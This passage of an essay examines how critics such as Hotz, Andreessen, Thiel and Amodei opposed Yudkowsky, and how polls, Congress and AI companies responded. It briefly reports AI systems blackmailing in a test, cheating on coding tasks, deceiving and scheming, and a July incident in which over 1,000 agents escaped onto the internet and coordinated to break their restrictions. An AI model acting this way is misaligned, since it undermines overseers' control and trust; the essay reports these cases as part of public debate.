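George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, debated Yudkowsky in August 2023. He wrote the next day that he was glad they had found a factual disagreement, which was about whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would find a way to cooperate. Researchers at his institute had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code. Hotz was 99% sure that complex systems in the real world could not, and said that his source code was the last thing he would give to someone he was negotiating with.

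Whether AIs can make binding deals with one another matters because people might survive among AIs that cannot trust one another and have to compete for human help. AIs that could make such deals might agree to divide everything among themselves. Hotz has the stronger practical argument about source code, but he has to be right about every kind of deal AIs might invent.

He also expected a slow takeoff. He estimated that all the world's computers had about 2 zettaflops of computing power and all human brains had 160,000, so machines needed about 16 doublings to catch up. At his estimate of four years per doubling, that would take more than 60 years. The calculation assumes that chip factories expand only in proportion to the chips already in use. It also adds up human brains as if eight billion people thought as a single mind, an assumption Yudkowsky had attacked in his argument with LeCun.

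The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, wrote a longer reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the AI safety community has no standard argument but does have "a central figure", Yudkowsky. They object that he and Soares offer parables where a reader would expect evidence.

Their best argument is about the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in a neural network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely grow up to condemn it too. This is a reason to think training will work better than Yudkowsky expects, though upbringing also teaches some children to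 behave well only while someone is watching.

The complaint in Barnett and colleagues' title, that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is hard to refute, is partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an AI that tried blackmail in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, but they treat friendly behavior as weak evidence because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. But unlike a chatbot, the colleague was not repeatedly trained to seem generous. Barnett and colleagues' own view is also hard to refute. They say that the bad behavior Yudkowsky and Soares cite is human rather than alien, but people have done nearly every bad thing an AI could imitate, so almost any bad behavior could be called human. A reader replied that a single superintelligent human with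 selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

They conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science, meaning that it reasons at length about ideal, all-powerful beings that nobody can observe. They also say that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky as a religious leader. Their criticism is much better than Andreessen's because readers can check it against the book. But reasoning about something that does not exist yet is not always theology. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They had well-tested equations for this, while Yudkowsky has nothing comparable.

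### Thiel's Antichrist

Andreessen makes his best objection to a ban late in his essay, well after the cult charge. He argues that anyone can learn to build AI, so stopping it would take a world government that watched every computer, which would leave no free society to protect. He softened this in the Stratechery interview, granting that advanced chips are easier to control than software because making them takes highly specialized machinery, though he doubted that controls would last long. Yudkowsky wants to control those chips rather than every computer, but an international body that could inspect data centers and have them destroyed would still hold a great deal of power.

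Peter Thiel put this worry in religious terms. He had publicly expressed disappointment with the institute he once funded by January 2023, when *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) printed part of his talk at the Oxford Union. He recalled backing people who wanted faster progress and finding by 2015 that they had become something like an "escapist Burning Man camp" and then something "Luddite". As evidence, he read out a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI and should try to die with slightly more dignity.

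Thiel was right that the mood had changed, but Yudkowsky's alarm was older than Thiel implied. It dated from around 2002, before Thiel began funding the institute in 2005. The hope of building a safe AI in time disappeared later. Thiel gave no technical reason in the talk to think that hope was justified.

In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes recordings obtained by the Washington Post, in which Thiel says that today's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which also draws on recordings, reports that in the second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Thunberg "legionnaires of the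 Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. Thiel thinks the Antichrist will win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. He has since developed the theory in the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes him to mean that such people are naive rather than wicked, and serve the Antichrist without knowing it.

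Even without the Antichrist, Thiel's argument contains a reasonable fear, since governments do use emergencies to gain powers that they are slow to give back. But Yudkowsky does not want to stop all science. He was prepared to exempt some AI for biology from his ban, and Barnett and colleagues note that he and Soares seem to favor making people more intelligent. He has also asked for a treaty between states, which falls well short of a world government. A world state might be worse than some risk from AI, but to make that comparison Thiel would need to say how large he thinks the risk is. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel's theory condemns nearly everyone who might regulate his investments, and that it leaves no room to discuss AI regulation in good faith.

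*The Church of Silicon*, a commentary hostile to Thiel, reports that Yudkowsky responded by noting that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view of AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief.

### Amodei on "doomerism"

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who shares some of Yudkowsky's fears, made a milder comparison with religion. He published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In it, he tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable or thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" rose to the top and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

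Amodei names nobody in that passage, although a footnote gives LeCun as an example of the opposite mistake, the belief that AI could not become dangerous unprompted. Yudkowsky fits much of the description. He became famous in those years, he demanded extreme measures, and he regards extinction as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence. But he does not think doom is inevitable, or he would have no reason to propose a treaty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei, to look like the sensible middle, was attacking anyone who spoke too plainly.

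Amodei disagrees with the pessimists less than his language suggests. He thinks they have mistaken a "vague conceptual argument" for a proof, and that people who don't work with AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out wrong. In his experience, models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives rather than pursuing a single goal. But he also writes that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that models have already deceived, schemed and cheated. He concludes that an AI turning against people is a real danger, but that nobody can show from first principles that it is even probable.

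## Did the opposition weaken or strengthen him?

The main reason to think the attacks hurt Yudkowsky is that most people cannot judge an argument about machines that do not exist yet, so they look at who makes it and who takes it seriously. Once LeCun had questioned his training and Andreessen had described the people around him as a cult, a senator or professor who repeated his claims risked looking foolish too. Opponents could also use him against people with milder views by asking anyone who wanted safety tests whether they also wanted to bomb data centers.

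The attacks may also have helped him. Andreessen and Thiel had invested in technology companies, and a critic whom such men denounce looks independent of the industry, which matters a lot when the public distrusts it. Their attacks also brought his name to people who would never have read LessWrong. Altman's 2023 posts made Yudkowsky harder to dismiss as a nobody, because the head of OpenAI was calling him critical to the decision to start the company.

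Both effects could be real at once, because voters, politicians and AI researchers do not all trust the same people.

### Readers and voters

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on September 16, 2025, and made the New York Times best-seller lists dated October 5 for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-books. Those lists reflect a single week's sales, so they show only that Yudkowsky could find a large audience quickly. The newspaper had helped by publishing Kevin Roose's profile of him, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), four days before the book appeared. In it, Roose recalled the 99.5% estimate. By the fall of 2026, viewers could also see Yudkowsky in the documentary *The AI Doc* on Netflix.

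Reviewers disagreed about the book, but most discussed its argument. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari praised its clarity, called its conclusions "hard to swallow", and urged everyone with a stake in the future to read it. Steven Levy of Wired thought its scenarios were too bizarre to be true but said he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Adam Becker attacked the book in the Atlantic but wrote that its authors were not grifters: "They are just wrong." But the cult charge had reached the general press. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual.

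Many Americans now fear that AI will cause human extinction, though the share varies with the question asked. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

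These numbers do not form a trend. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that "concerned" is a much weaker word than "likely". The comment was about a 2023 YouGov poll in which 46% were concerned. People may say they are very concerned because extinction would be very bad, however likely they think it is.

YouGov provides a better measure of change because it asked the same question in 2023 and 2026. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. So several years of ridicule did not stop concern from rising among liberals, though it did not rise among conservatives. Andreessen supported Trump in 2024, and liberals who came to see the technology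 industry as Trump's ally may have become more willing to believe its critics. That would fit the view that hostile billionaires helped Yudkowsky, but it is only a guess, because liberals had other reasons to dislike AI.

The public also shares his fear much more than it supports his remedy. When Quinnipiac University offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47% wanted it slower and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That stop would be temporary, while Yudkowsky wants an indefinite one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Most voters also don't act on the fear. In the poll that Jain describes, just 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as important.

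Few of these people are likely to have an opinion of Yudkowsky himself. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% of 2,000 adults surveyed in April were not familiar with Altman and another 24% felt neither favorable nor unfavorable toward him. Yudkowsky runs no famous company and is presumably much less well known. If so, the insults and compliments can't have changed many voters' minds directly, and would have worked mostly through journalists, politicians and people who work on AI.

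### Congress

Yudkowsky's most visible contact in Washington is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*, a notice from the senator's office dated February 4, 2026, announced a trip to California that month. On March 4 Sanders posted a video in which he asked "some of the leading AI experts", including Yudkowsky, whether AI put humanity in danger, so the two probably met in February. During the trip Sanders said at Stanford University that he wanted to "slow this thing down", according to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* in the Guardian.

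Six months later Sanders proposed something close to what Yudkowsky wants. On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against building it anywhere. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill is milder than Yudkowsky's plan in that it would pause other advanced AI only until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

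Sanders was willing to show Yudkowsky to his followers, so he evidently did not think the association would ruin him. But he has relied on others for authority. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the announcement of the bill, does not mention Yudkowsky. It cites the AI companies' own promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous, and an incident that came to light in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. When Sanders wrote about extinction in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), he quoted Bengio and the Nobel laureate Hinton. He also arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026)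 lists the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July incident.

This is consistent with Yudkowsky's ideas having become respectable faster than he did. It would also make sense even if no one had attacked him, since a senator looking for a witness would probably prefer a Nobel laureate to a man without a high school diploma.

Most of Sanders's opponents attacked him on other grounds. In April, Andreessen and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized him for inviting scientists from China to a panel on AI, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Del Schlangen objected to the bill's definitions in the libertarian magazine Reason, arguing in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

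The ridicule came largely from writers who are themselves critical of the AI companies. In May the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who both accuse the industry of exaggerating what AI can do, devoted a podcast episode to Sanders's "descent into doomerism", titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). "X-risk" is short for existential risk. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, said in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* that Sanders's talk of extinction was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Sanders seems to have accepted the criticism. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in a Senate speech after the November midterms, he said he knew some people would call him an alarmist, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

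### The AI companies

In 2026 people at the leading AI companies began asking for some of the restraint Yudkowsky had demanded. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

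In November Amodei made more specific proposals in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2": outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company used a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. On Yudkowsky's view, a three-month wait would achieve very little. But Amodei does concede that companies may need governments to slow them down, a point Altman's 2023 case for short timelines had downplayed.

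It is hard to give Yudkowsky much of the credit. Altman's 2023 posts are probably still the warmest acknowledgment he has received from the head of a major AI company, but they credited him with speeding up AI. Amodei had spent part of January distancing himself from "doomerism". Both men also had more recent reasons to worry, including the July incident at OpenAI.

Posts by an OpenAI employee known as Roon show how mixed feelings inside the industry can be. Asked on September 13 why important people in AI so rarely engaged with arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Soares, Roon answered that "they aren't taken very seriously". Roon blamed the two men's circle for making itself hard to take seriously and complained that Soares had looked at home among the "crazies" on Tucker Carlson's show. Roon then called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and "a good man"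 who had done much to save the world, and added that taking him seriously meant suppressing an "immune reaction".

One employee's posts can't represent a whole industry, but they help explain how Yudkowsky could influence people who would be embarrassed to cite him. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) reproduces the exchange in the newsletter Very Sane AI and thinks this pair of opinions is extremely common. Gyges, who is hostile to Yudkowsky, also says that people who share Yudkowsky's ideas often play down or deny his influence. If Gyges is right, Yudkowsky's reputation reduces the credit he gets more than it reduces his influence.

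### The cult label spreads

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of making a language model. He had done the same work at OpenAI. In his resignation post, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, and Axios reported that the post had been viewed more than 115 million times (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

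The usual charges against Yudkowsky did not fit Coxon, who had helped build frontier models and had given up money to speak. Within about a week, though, Duncan (2026) answered Coxon's warning in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* by writing at length about Yudkowsky's circle. Duncan argues that readers cannot judge such a warning without understanding the people who make it, and that the loudest of them come from one 25-year-old internet subculture. Duncan describes the subculture's solstice ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly five hundred people, many of them employees of AI organizations, gathered to sing and listen to readings about the possible end of humanity.

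A Chinese version of the essay, Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), goes further. It concludes that Coxon may be sincere, but that the people who evaluate AI systems and the people who build them belong to the same small social circle. To address this, it proposes compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results, and outside oversight.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes a related complaint through a parody in which governments ignore the drones hitting airliners and hand drone safety to bloggers who fear superintelligent dogs with thumbs. Greenwood thinks that talk of extinction crowds out ordinary harms such as scams and lost jobs, and that it suits AI companies that want to write their own rules. Gyges says more bluntly that everyone else in AI safety is "in effect, a smokescreen" for a core group around Yudkowsky, and that these people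 should not make policy.

Andreessen used the cult charge to argue for leaving AI companies alone, but Greenwood wants the government to regulate AI as carefully as it regulated drones, with experienced specialists in charge. The demand for disclosure and replication is a good one, whether or not people in Berkeley have sung about extinction. Greenwood also has some public support. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. But "smokescreen" is far too strong a word for a field that includes Hinton and Bengio, and Yudkowsky's own plan would not suit the companies at all.

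These essays are the best evidence that the opposition hurt Yudkowsky's cause. His reputation now harms other people, including a researcher whose credentials and sacrifice should have protected him. Yudkowsky supplied some of the critics' material himself. Gyges and Greenwood both return to his 2023 TIME essay more than three years after it appeared, and Gyges quotes the passage about running some risk of nuclear exchange. Gyges also uses Altman's posts against Yudkowsky, citing them to show how far Yudkowsky's influence reaches.

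### Doubts among his allies

Some people who worry about AI would rather have a different spokesman. Clara Collier reviewed the 2025 book in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good). She found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and thought its biggest weakness was that both men are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that new evidence does not change their minds. Yudkowsky became known for teaching people to change theirs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long supported regulating AI, wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that things are worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

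Unlike Andreessen, these critics accept that AI is dangerous, and they fear that overstating the case will make the danger easier to dismiss. The opposite risk is that a spokesman who sounds moderate will fail to convey an emergency, if there is one.

Many safety advocates have avoided the question by staying out of public view. Understanding AI reports that they have long preferred research and persuading elites to public activism. Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, which drew about 200 people and was the largest AI safety protest in American history. Its organizer, Michaël Trazzi, called for AI companies to pause if everyone else did too, a demand he chose because he thought their employees and leaders could support it. Other campaigners have looked for new voices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship for online creators, including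 former climate activists and a recruit from TikTok's book community, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Campaigners have also partnered with established figures such as the author and YouTuber Hank Green.

### Timing and experiments

Concern about AI rose after the attacks on Yudkowsky began, but the timing doesn't show that the attacks caused the rise or that they did nothing to slow it. ChatGPT reached the public before the TIME essay and most of the insults. Hinton and Bengio, who had a standing that Yudkowsky lacked, began warning of extinction in 2023. Then AI systems started to misbehave in ways that made the news. Any of these could have raised concern even if Yudkowsky had kept quiet. They could also have hidden a loss of support caused by the cult charge.

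In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning an event that would make it socially acceptable to worry. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* wrote that he seemed to have been wrong, and that there had been a fire alarm. If the commenter is right, much of the change in opinion was due more to the technology than to anyone's reputation.

The warning Coxon gave when he resigned was an old one, but it spread far more widely than earlier ones. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) set out to explain why two days later. Coxon's position as an insider may not have been the reason, because he also spoke only weeks after the July incident, so his resignation is not a clean test of whether the messenger matters. A huge audience also doesn't guarantee a change of mind. Quinnipiac University found that the share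 of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had barely moved between March and the end of September, though fear of extinction may have moved more.

A controlled experiment could do better by attributing the same argument to Yudkowsky for some randomly chosen groups and to Hinton for others. Half of each group would also see an attack on the named author before being asked how likely extinction is. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) comes closer to this than an ordinary poll. The firm told respondents to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this "fairly convincing" and conservatives did not. The result matches the split in YouGov's figures, but conservatives may have doubted the danger itself rather than the three men.

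Engagious also found that people supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, advocates can get a good deal of regulation passed without persuading anyone that Yudkowsky is right. They could not get a worldwide halt that way, because few people would accept such a drastic measure unless they thought the danger was real.
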